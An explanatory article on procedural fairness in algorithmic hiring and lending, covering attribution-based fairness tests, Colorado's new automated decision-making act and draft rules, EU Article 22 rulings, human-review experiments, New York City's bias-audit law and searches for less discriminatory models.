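They checked the test on one synthetic and eight real datasets. Models chosen because they favoured one group scored 0.012 or less on all nine. Supposedly fair models, trained only on features with little correlation to the protected characteristic, scored between 0.943 and 1.000 on eight datasets but only 0.525 on German Credit. That dataset has just 1,000 records, of which 200 were available for matching, so many "similar" pairs were not very similar. Drawing the pairs from all 1,000 raised the score to 0.708.

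Running the test on one feature at a time can help find the source of a problem. In the synthetic data, it identified the protected characteristic and its planted proxy every time. On Adult Income, it always identified sex and "relationship", and sometimes race and weekly working hours.

Wang and colleagues then tried two fixes. The first deleted the unfair features and retrained the model, which lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average. The second kept the trained model and adjusted it with a penalty on its sensitivity to those features. This lowered accuracy by 1.8 points but changed the model's overall logic less. Both fixes made explanations more alike and narrowed the gaps in outcomes.

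A pass is weaker evidence than a fail. The score is a significance level, so it depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the difference, and the test missed some unfair models when it used fewer pairs. An ordinary model trained on the COMPAS data, with race among its inputs, passed with an average score of 0.619. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that a model can use a sensitive feature and still have a fair process. They may be right, but the model's rates of high-risk predictions differed by 24 percentage points between the groups, compared with 13 points in the data.

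Matching also hides some proxies. If each applicant from B is paired with someone from A in the same postcode, a model that penalises that postcode treats the pair alike, even if most residents belong to B. In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), models that gave the protected characteristic no weight scored at or near 1.0 on this test, but their selection rates still differed between groups.

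### Same prediction, different reasoning

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, use attributions to look for a problem that output constraints cannot detect. A lender might approve a man because of his credit score and a similar woman because of her employment history. Popoola and Sheppard sort each case by comparing the person with a counterpart from the other group:

| | Same reasoning | Different reasoning |
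|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | Fair in both respects | Hidden bias |
| Different prediction | Unfair outcome | Unfair in both respects |

"Reasoning" here means only the pattern of attributions. To find a person's counterpart, the method takes people from the other group with the same true label, for example people who also repaid their loans, and picks the one with the closest financial features, after putting the features on a common scale. Experts choose these features, which might include income and credit score but exclude strong proxies such as postcode. The counterpart is always a real person, which avoids made-up, unlikely combinations of features.

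The attributions come from integrated gradients, a technique that moves in a straight line from a reference point, the baseline, to the person's actual features. For feature j:

attribution = (person's value − baseline value) × average sensitivity of the score to feature j along the line

The choice of baseline affects how much a feature appears to contribute for each person. Suppose a man earns $60,000, his female counterpart earns $62,000, and the model gives income the same weight for both. The average income is $50,000 for his group and $55,000 for hers. With separate baselines, income's contribution is proportional to $10,000 for him and $7,000 for her, so the higher earner seems to get less credit. If both calculations start from his group's average, the figures are $10,000 and $12,000, and the difference reflects only their incomes. Popoola and Sheppard therefore use the average features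 of people with the first person's group and label as the baseline for both members of each pair.

The reasoning gap between two people is half the distance between their lists of attributions, after scaling each list to length 1 so that only the relative importance of the features counts. If the attributions for two features are (3, 4) for one person and (4, 3) for the other, the scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the distance is 0.28 and the reasoning gap is 0.14. The gap is 0 when the scaled lists are identical, 0.71 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are exact opposites.

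Training then minimises a sum of three terms:

prediction loss + λ₁ × [(TPR gap)² + (FPR gap)²] + λ₂ × average of (reasoning gap)²

In the main experiments, both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, are 1. Training takes roughly three to five times as long as usual, but using the finished model takes no longer.

Popoola and Sheppard compared their method with an unconstrained neural network and five fairness methods, two of which have not been described yet. The disparate impact remover alters feature values to make a person's group harder to predict from them, and the Lagrangian method adjusts penalties on unequal error rates during training. The results below are for the Adult Income dataset, with sex as the protected characteristic. The equalised-odds gap is the larger of the between-group gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the positive predictive value and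 the true positive rate.

| Method | Equalised-odds gap | Reasoning gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.124 | 0.478 | 0.678 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.297 | 0.582 | 0.505 |
| Group thresholds | 0.351 | 0.602 | 0.534 |
| Reductions | 0.048 | 0.600 | 0.627 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.479 | 0.682 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.158 | 0.485 | 0.657 |
| Popoola and Sheppard | 0.062 | 0.083 | 0.656 |

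Their strongest evidence comes from the reductions method, which penalises violations of a fairness criterion during training. It cut the equalised-odds gap from 0.124 to 0.048, but the reasoning gap rose from 0.478 to 0.600 and the share of people in the hidden-bias category rose from 68% to 93%. Their own method reduced the reasoning gap to 0.083 and the share to 1%, with a small loss in F1.

On German Credit, Popoola and Sheppard's method had a reasoning gap of 0.208, while every other method had a gap of at least 0.536. On US mortgage data from 2024, the unconstrained model had a gap of 0.360. Popoola and Sheppard report their own method's gap on this data as 0.159 in the results table but 0.26 in the text.

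### Does the reasoning gap measure unfair reasoning?

A model can have equal error rates across groups and still treat those groups inconsistently. For example, it could score group A on degrees and group B on experience, and be wrong equally often for both. Popoola and Sheppard make the stronger claim that existing fairness methods leave most people subject to this inconsistency, but their evidence is weak.

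On Adult Income, four of the five "outcome-fair" models in the comparison had wider equalised-odds gaps than the unconstrained network, and only the reductions method narrowed the gap. The other four therefore cannot show what happens when a fairness method succeeds.

The result for group thresholds is also puzzling. That method changes only the cut-offs, not the network, yet the reasoning gap rose from 0.478 to 0.602, and Popoola and Sheppard do not explain why. The figure for reductions raises a similar doubt, because that method normally produces a random mixture of models rather than a single network with its own attributions. Their earlier paper, *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), reported an equalised-odds gap of 0.175 for group thresholds on Adult Income, half the later figure, so the set-up evidently matters a great deal.

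The pairs are a further weakness. Popoola and Sheppard say they do not claim "causal counterfactual validity". On Adult Income, they matched people on capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours and occupation, but not on education. A model that predicts income from education will give different explanations for a graduate and a school-leaver who work the same hours in the same occupation, and the difference may have nothing to do with sex. Training the model to give them matching explanations may stop it from using education.

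Even close matches can produce a large gap. Suppose income is the only feature and the baseline is $50,000. Two people who earn $51,000 and $49,000 then have attributions of equal size but opposite sign. After scaling, the reasoning gap is 1, the maximum, although the model applies the same rule to both. Such extremes are rarer with many features, but the problem remains.

The synthetic data suggest that this kind of noise is substantial. Their true labels depended only on ten financial features, which were unrelated to the group. An ordinary network predicted the labels almost perfectly, but 39% of people still fell into the hidden-bias category. Much of that is probably due to imperfect matching. The percentages also depend on how large a gap counts as "different reasoning", and the paper does not give a cut-off.

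Popoola and Sheppard partly acknowledge that their method has an advantage because it is trained on the score used to judge it. A model can also score well by hardly distinguishing between people. When they trained a model on German Credit with the reasoning penalty but no equalised-odds penalty, its equalised-odds gap was exactly zero and its F1 was 0.8235. In that dataset 70% of applicants are good credit risks, so a model that approved everyone would get exactly those figures. That is a simpler explanation than Popoola and Sheppard's, which is that consistent reasoning promotes equal outcomes.

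Their earlier paper gives some support to a more modest claim. Across 140 trained models, the equalised-odds gap explained only about 6% of the variation in a different measure of reasoning, and on Adult Income the two were almost unrelated. But that measure compared explanations of the same person from two groups' baselines. The later paper rejects separate baselines for a matched pair because they mix differences between group averages with discrimination, and much the same objection applies to the earlier measure.

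*MESD* (2026), also by Popoola and Sheppard, assumes that different people should get different explanations, so it compares how stable the explanations are rather than what they contain. The method makes small random changes to each person's features, measures how far the attributions move, and compares the averages between groups, including groups defined by more than one attribute, such as Black women. This avoids using imperfect pairs, but it could miss a model that consistently relied on postcode, because that model's explanations could be perfectly stable.

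A dishonest developer can also manipulate attributions. Popoola and Sheppard's survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), cites 2020 work by Slack and colleagues showing that SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, can be made to hide discrimination. These tools probe a model by feeding it altered versions of a person's record, many of which look unlike any real record. A developer can build a model that detects the altered records and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. The survey concludes that explanations calculated after training cannot certify a fair process if they rely only on the model's inputs and outputs.

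Looking inside the model helps, but feature attributions can be misleading. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dimanov and colleagues altered trained networks until the attribution for the protected characteristic was close to zero, but the outcomes remained unfair. Wang and colleagues' second repair extends the same technique to all the features that their test identifies. They believe that this repair reduces the features' real influence. The narrower outcome gaps support this belief, but low attributions alone would not prove it.

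Attribution tests are therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. An employer that learns that "relationship" has a different effect for women and men knows where to look next. If it needs firmer assurance about the process, the survey's comparison of model types favours scorecards and other models simple enough to read directly. A scorecard that gives three points for a degree and one for each year of experience applies the same rule to everyone, and the employer can check this without an explanation tool, though whether experience is fair to count is still a matter of judgement.

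## Notice, explanation, appeal and human review

In law, "procedural fairness" means something different from the tests just described. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, object that machine-learning researchers use the term for the study of which features lead to a model's output, citing Grgić-Hlača and colleagues as an example. They call this view "narrow and misguided". They describe procedural justice as a matter of the system around an algorithm, including how the institution governs its decision-makers, how much care those decision-makers take and whether the people affected can contest the result.

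The objection is sound, because a hiring model could pass every test of its reasoning even if the employer never told applicants that the model existed. But the tests have a use that Xiang and Raji don't mention. A rejected applicant sees only the decision in their own case, so they cannot detect that a model gives experience more weight in group A than in group B. The applicant may know, though, that the dates in their record are wrong, which no test of the model would reveal.

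### What each safeguard can correct

Suppose the hiring model gives a qualified applicant from group B a score of 0.52, below the threshold of 0.6. The cause could be any of the following:

| What went wrong | Example | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The software that read the résumé missed three years of experience | Correcting the record and scoring it again |
| Wrong application | The employer used a model built for sales jobs to fill an accounting post | Checking how the employer used the system, then repeating the decision |
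| Wrong rule | The model marks down anyone with a gap in employment, whatever the reason | A reviewer who can depart from the rule, or a change to the model |
| None of these | The model works as intended, but this is one of the 20% of qualified people it misses | New evidence, such as a work sample, or nothing |

Notice and explanation don't correct any of these by themselves. They matter because applicants won't ask for the data behind a score if they don't know that a model was involved, or look for missing years of experience if they don't know that experience counted against them.

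Appeals are a poor way to fix a faulty rule. If a model wrongly penalises gaps in employment, a successful appeal helps the person who made it, but the model keeps marking down everyone else with a gap until someone at the company notices the pattern and changes the rule.

Appeals can also create a gap between groups if people in one group are more likely to appeal, even when reviewers treat everyone alike. The hiring model rejects 10 qualified people from A and 4 from B, so the true positive rate is 80% in both. If 5 of the 10 and 1 of the 4 ask for a review, and all six succeed, the true positive rate rises to 90% (45/50) in A and 85% (17/20) in B.

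### A rejected applicant in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is due to give such an applicant several procedural rights from January 1, 2027. The act covers technology that uses personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output, if the output "materially influences" an important decision about someone's job, home, education, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, so an employer cannot avoid the act simply by having a recruiter make the final choice. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the act also applies to small organisations and nonprofits.

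The applicant's first right is notice. Before a model influences the decision, the employer must make clear that it uses one and how the applicant can find out more. A prominent link near the application form is enough.

Within 30 days of the rejection, the employer must describe the decision and the model's part in it in plain language. It must also explain the applicant's rights and offer a simple way to learn the model's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used. The act does not expressly require the employer to give its reasons, but the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would. Under the draft, the employer would have to disclose the score if it was a principal reason, and "internal standards" would be too vague an explanation.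 If the model had inferred an applicant's socioeconomic status from their employment history and location, and this had led to the rejection, the employer would have to tell the applicant. An employer that could not explain the main reasons accurately would be in breach, even if the model was a vendor's opaque product. Many explanations would probably come from feature attributions, which have the weaknesses already described.

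The applicant can then ask for the data and have factual errors corrected. This right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so the applicant can have two years of experience corrected to five but cannot dispute the 0.52 itself. The August draft would partly address this by requiring the employer, on request, to repeat the decision with the corrected data and report the result. If the employer got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it, the applicant's word would be enough.

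Finally, the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in conducting such reviews
- not default to the model's output
- have enough information to understand the model's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors

The employer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could be a large exception. The August draft would make the employer prove that a review was unreasonable, taking into account the review's cost, the employer's size and the harm to the applicant. It would presume a review reasonable if someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Its examples of such a need concern housing, and one job rejection probably would not qualify.

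The draft distinguishes a malfunction from a problem with the model itself. If the model seems to have malfunctioned, the reviewer may have it corrected and repeat the decision. If it used the wrong factors or lacked important information, the reviewer would probably have to examine the person's own evidence. In one example, a tenant's record lists breaches of the rental agreement but not the investigations that cleared the tenant. Rerunning the same model would be pointless, so the reviewer has to read the evidence.

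In another example, a shop refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer finds that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This review would do little for a customer who believes the threshold is unfair, because the reviewer checked only that the system followed its rule.

Delay is a further problem in hiring. The employer has 30 days to send the explanation and, under the August draft, another 45 to complete a review. Even an applicant who replies at once could wait 75 days, by which time someone else may have the job. The draft would suspend an adverse decision during the review "where possible", but employers cannot reasonably be expected to keep every post open.

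### The dispute over the rules

The state issued a revised draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objects to several parts of it, including the presumption that a model influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the model's output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this penalises accuracy, because the presumption also covers a reviewer who independently agrees with a good model. The objection has some merit, but an employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the reviewer examined substantial information independently, so the main burden is keeping a record of what the reviewer did.

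Crenshaw also complains that the rule on human review is stricter than the act, which Crenshaw says requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. But the act also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the model's output. The objection to naming every source of personal data is stronger. The act requires employers to disclose "sources", but under the draft they would have to know where their vendors, and those vendors' own suppliers, got the data.

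EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, joined two other organisations in asking for stronger rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups wanted changes and more time to comply.

### The law that Colorado replaced

The new act replaces SB 24-205, a 2024 Colorado law that Byte Back (2026) describes as the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. The earlier law imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and users of "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new act drops that duty, along with mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which are meant to identify potential harm before it occurs.

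The old law never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that it was due to start on June 30, 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had confirmed he would not enforce it that summer. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14.

The old law would have required employers to take steps against discrimination whether or not anyone complained. The new act mostly leaves it to individuals to act after a rejection. An employer whose model selects 45% of group A and 24% of group B can comply fully with the new act by sending its notices on time and handling requests properly.

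The new act confirms that developers and employers can still be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, and that using a model is no defence. A court would divide fault between them, and the act voids contract terms that make one cover liability arising from the other's discriminatory conduct.

Applicants cannot sue under Colorado's new act itself. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of enforcement, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

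In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the start date, but on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan still gave it as January 1. The rules were still in draft at the October 26 public hearing, and the attorney general's office must adopt them before January 1, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The signed act does not make the start date conditional on completing the rules, although Davis Polk describes it that way. Employers may therefore have only days to read the final version. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust, but Crenshaw notes that this promise is not binding.

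### European rights over automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers a narrower class of decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent or authorised by law. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People also have rights to correct inaccurate data and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

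In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan, and the person asked SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, how it had arrived at their score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. If the court had accepted that argument, employers and lenders might have used the word "solely" to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. The lender would then have been responsible for a score it could not explain, and the company that could explain it would have owed the borrower nothing under Article 22.

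The same reasoning plausibly applies to a vendor that scores job applicants for an employer. If recruiters almost always follow the score, the vendor is making decisions within the meaning of Article 22. If the score is one consideration among several, the vendor probably isn't, though Colorado's act could still apply.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, the court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. The rejected job applicant might learn, for example, that five years of experience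 instead of two would have raised the score from 0.52 to 0.64. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Colorado's act allows the company to withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the applicant that it has done so.

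California takes a third approach in regulations that also start on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only when a business uses a model's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations therefore do not apply to employers that provide this kind of review from the start. Other employers must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. There is an exception for tools that only assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided that they work and do not discriminate unlawfully, so the right to a procedure depends partly on the model's results.

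### Does human review reduce bias?

All these laws depend on people noticing when a model is wrong, and the experimental evidence on this is discouraging. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre report an experiment in which 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some worked with a generic system that discriminated, and others with one programmed to be fair.

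The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, so correcting the model helped more than human oversight did in this experiment. The participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions, however. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also pointed to a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

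In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés. The fifth was unqualified, which helped to disguise the purpose of the study. Names and membership of student or professional groups indicated race. Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

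Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant. When participants took a test of unconscious associations before screening, they selected candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job 13% more often. This effect is useful but far too small to offset a severely biased model.

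Both experiments tested people who received a recommendation while making the first decision. In an appeal, the applicant has pointed out a possible mistake and may have supplied new evidence, so the results are stronger evidence against routine oversight than against appeals. The Washington experiment also used simulated recommendations that were deliberately one-sided in some rounds, and its participants had no real vacancies to fill.

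Ben Green argues that the problem is relying on human oversight in the first place. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them, and that the policies make it seem legitimate to use defective algorithms. If a harmful decision comes to light, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to stop it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would have a chance to review the agency's case before the algorithm was used.

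This argument is persuasive for routine oversight. It is less so for appeals, because even a very accurate model will sometimes be given an incorrect record, and people's weakness at supervising machines is a poor reason to refuse a correction. Green's demand for evidence could apply to appeals too. An employer could plant known mistakes in a sample of cases and count how many its reviewers find.

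Review is most likely to help when the reviewer has information that the model lacked, such as the cleared breaches in the Colorado tenant's case. A recruiter who rereads the same résumé and score has little reason to reach a different conclusion. It also seems sensible for reviewers to form a view before they see the score, and they need enough time and independence to act on that view. Colorado's August draft would partly meet these conditions. The reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or, where feasible, that person's subordinate. Reviewers could not use automated decision-making technology in the review, and the company would have to protect them from retaliation.

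The draft would also require a record of who conducted each review, when, with what evidence and for what reason. Such records could reveal that a reviewer confirms every rejection within a minute. But the draft does not require companies to compare results between groups, so a reviewer who mainly reversed decisions for applicants from group A could go undetected. It also counts a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, although a reviewer can reverse a decision for a bad reason.

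### A say in the rules

People affected by a model can also help choose its rules before it makes any decisions. Amsterdam, for example, consulted its participation council for welfare recipients. This kind of participation can address a wrong rule, whereas an individual appeal usually leaves the rule in place.

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested what people gain from explanations and control. In a laboratory, an algorithm divided goods among group members. Participants learned which standard of fairness the algorithm followed, then saw how their stated preferences had led to the division, and finally could change it together.

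Learning the standard did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Explaining the outcome led some participants to think it fairer and others to think it less fair. Participants consistently thought the division fairer when they could change it, because they could adapt it to circumstances the algorithm had no information about, and because they saw, in trying to improve it, that no division was perfect.

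Thibaut and Walker's disputants valued the chance to present evidence even when someone else decided. Lee's participants responded best to control over the outcome, but they were dividing goods among themselves and could agree on a change. A rejected job applicant can't negotiate with the other applicants, so the closest equivalent to that control is probably a say in the criteria before the employer uses them.

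Two recent studies tested whether people without AI expertise can set such criteria. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) gave 26 people the job experts usually do when assessing a credit model. Each participant chose which features to check for unfairness, matched them with fairness metrics and set the largest gap they would accept. The study used the German Credit dataset, in which only 2 of the 20 features, age and gender, are legally protected.

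The participants looked well beyond those two features. They also chose different metrics for different features, whereas experts often apply the same metric to all of them. Experts commonly accept an impact ratio of 80% or a difference of up to 10% between groups. The participants set varying but stricter limits, and some preferred to design their own criteria.

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) followed this up with 18 people and the same data. Participants first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. They then saw cards describing eight standard metrics and used a prototype to turn their ideas into criteria a computer could check. When the prototype could not express an idea, a researcher helped the participant define it and wrote the code during the session. Sessions averaged about 95 minutes.

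One participant's criterion measured how often the model correctly identified good credit risks among foreign workers who had made late payments in the past. An audit by nationality alone could miss a problem in this subgroup. Participants could also set rules for how the model made predictions, for example that gender must contribute nothing or that being a foreign worker must matter less than credit history. Like fairness through unawareness, a rule that only excludes gender leaves proxies for gender in place.

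The studies show that lay people can produce precise criteria, at least with a researcher beside them, but not that a larger public would agree on any. The second study recruited its 18 participants through a university's postings and social media, and both studies used an old benchmark dataset instead of a working lender's records. The mathematical conflicts between criteria also apply to those lay people choose, so a lender that consulted its borrowers would still have to decide whose criteria to follow when they clashed.

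## Bias audits and the search for less discriminatory models

After an organisation has chosen a fairness criterion, it still has to find out how its model performs, through a bias audit, and whether a better model is available, through a search for less discriminatory models. Both are procedures, because an employer complies by carrying them out. But like output constraints, they deal with results for whole groups, not with how the employer treats an individual applicant.

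### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144 made New York City the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers tools that score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection interprets that phrase narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's.

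An employer with such a tool must go through these steps:

1. Find an independent auditor. The auditor must have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, and no job with or financial stake in the employer or the vendor.
2. Supply data on past use of the tool. If there is too little, the auditor may use test data, and in some cases the employer can rely on records pooled from several of the vendor's customers.
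3. Have the auditor calculate a rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women.
4. Publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the rates and the ratios. The summary must also give the number of people whose category is unknown.
5. Tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

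The employer can't use the tool if the last audit is more than a year old.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates, which gives the hiring model a ratio of 24/45, or 0.53. For a tool that only produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 55 people from A and 45 from B score above the median. B's ratio is then 45/55, or 0.82. The same model can produce both ratios because the employer's threshold of 0.6 is higher than the median and the groups differ more among the top scores. A vendor that audits its scores may therefore publish a reassuring ratio for a tool whose ratio is much lower in use.

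The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.05 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply to it. The city fines employers for failing to audit, publish or notify, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. The audit needs no data on who is qualified, which makes it practical but also means that a tool that picked people at random would get a nearly perfect ratio. It does not cover age or disability.

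### What employers published

Few employers have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. Each employer decides whether its tool falls within the narrow definition and doesn't have to publish that decision, so outsiders can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one the law doesn't cover. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The same discretion may explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in US employment law. An employer with a worse result can stop using the tool or conclude that the law never applied to the tool. The published ratios are therefore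 poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well because so few employers post notices.

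### Many models with the same accuracy

An audit that finds a ratio of 0.53 does not show whether the employer could have done better. Often the employer could have, because many different models can predict about equally well. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) examine this phenomenon, which arises because features overlap and data are limited. One hiring model may rely on years of experience and another on a work sample, and each may make about the same number of mistakes but about different people. Even two runs of the same training program can produce different models if they start from different random values.

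Suppose the employer trains a second hiring model that relies less on experience:

| | First model, A | First model, B | Second model, A | Second model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 40 | 16 | 38 | 18 |
| Unqualified, selected | 5 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| All selected | 45 | 24 | 42 | 27 |

Each model selects 69 people, of whom 56 are qualified, so the employer has no business reason to prefer the first. The second raises the impact ratio from 0.53 to 27/42, or 0.64. Under US law, the second model is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

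"Less discriminatory" refers here to selection rates. The second model is worse by equalised odds, since its true positive rates are 76% in A and 90% in B, while the first model's were equal. The choice of criterion therefore also matters when searching for a less discriminatory model.

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that companies should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models. A developer who stops at the first sufficiently accurate model may keep an unnecessary disparity. Applicants are badly placed to do this search because they have neither the training data nor the model. But switching between equally accurate models can change who is selected, and someone who loses an interview as a result can fairly ask why the employer chose the model that rejected them.

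### The search at Upstart

The best public account of a company's search for less discriminatory models concerns Upstart, an online lending platform whose model uses education and employment as well as credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart offered costlier loans to a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024, titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*.

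Employers usually have data on race, but US lenders generally may not ask personal-loan applicants for their race. An analyst searching for a less discriminatory lending model therefore starts by estimating it from surname and address. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is then 0.5 × 4 / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%.

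The analyst next compares approval rates and prices between groups. If there is a gap, the analyst trains alternative models by removing or replacing the features that contribute most to it, changing the training settings, or adding a penalty for disparity. The analyst then tests every model on borrowers whose data was not used to train any of them, and discards any model that another beats on both accuracy and disparity. Someone then has to choose among the remaining models.

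Relman Colfax, the monitor, found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate than white applicants, and it identified alternative models with a smaller gap. The final report records an impasse between the monitor and Upstart over whether those alternatives were good enough. The monitor treated an alternative as comparable if its accuracy fell within the range of uncertainty around the current model's accuracy, but Upstart did not accept this approach.

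An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a lender tests two models on the same 10,000 past borrowers. The current model classifies 8,650 correctly and the alternative 8,610. With a sample of this size, chance alone could move the first figure by about 67 in either direction, and the second is well within that range. But because both models were tested on the same borrowers, the lender can also look only at those on whom they disagree. Suppose there are 300, and the current model classifies 170 of them correctly and the alternative 130. If the models were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in fifty, so the alternative is probably slightly worse.

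A lender therefore has some reason to resist the monitor's test. But the stricter test shows only whether there is a loss, and with a large enough sample it will detect a loss too small to matter. Statistics cannot determine how many extra mistakes a lender should tolerate for a given reduction in disparity, because that is a question about money and fairness. Agreeing on the figure before the search began would have helped.

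### What a search can and cannot find

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove several limits in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. One is arithmetical. A perfect hiring model would select 50 people from A and 20 from B, a gap of 30 percentage points. With 100 people in each group, every mistake can narrow the gap by at most one point, so

gap in selection rates ≥ 30 − number of mistakes

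The first model makes 27 mistakes, counting both the qualified people it rejects and the unqualified people it selects. Any model with the same accuracy must therefore have a gap of at least 3 points, and equal selection rates would require at least 30 mistakes. The 3-point minimum is well below the first model's 21-point gap, but the available features may not allow any improvement.

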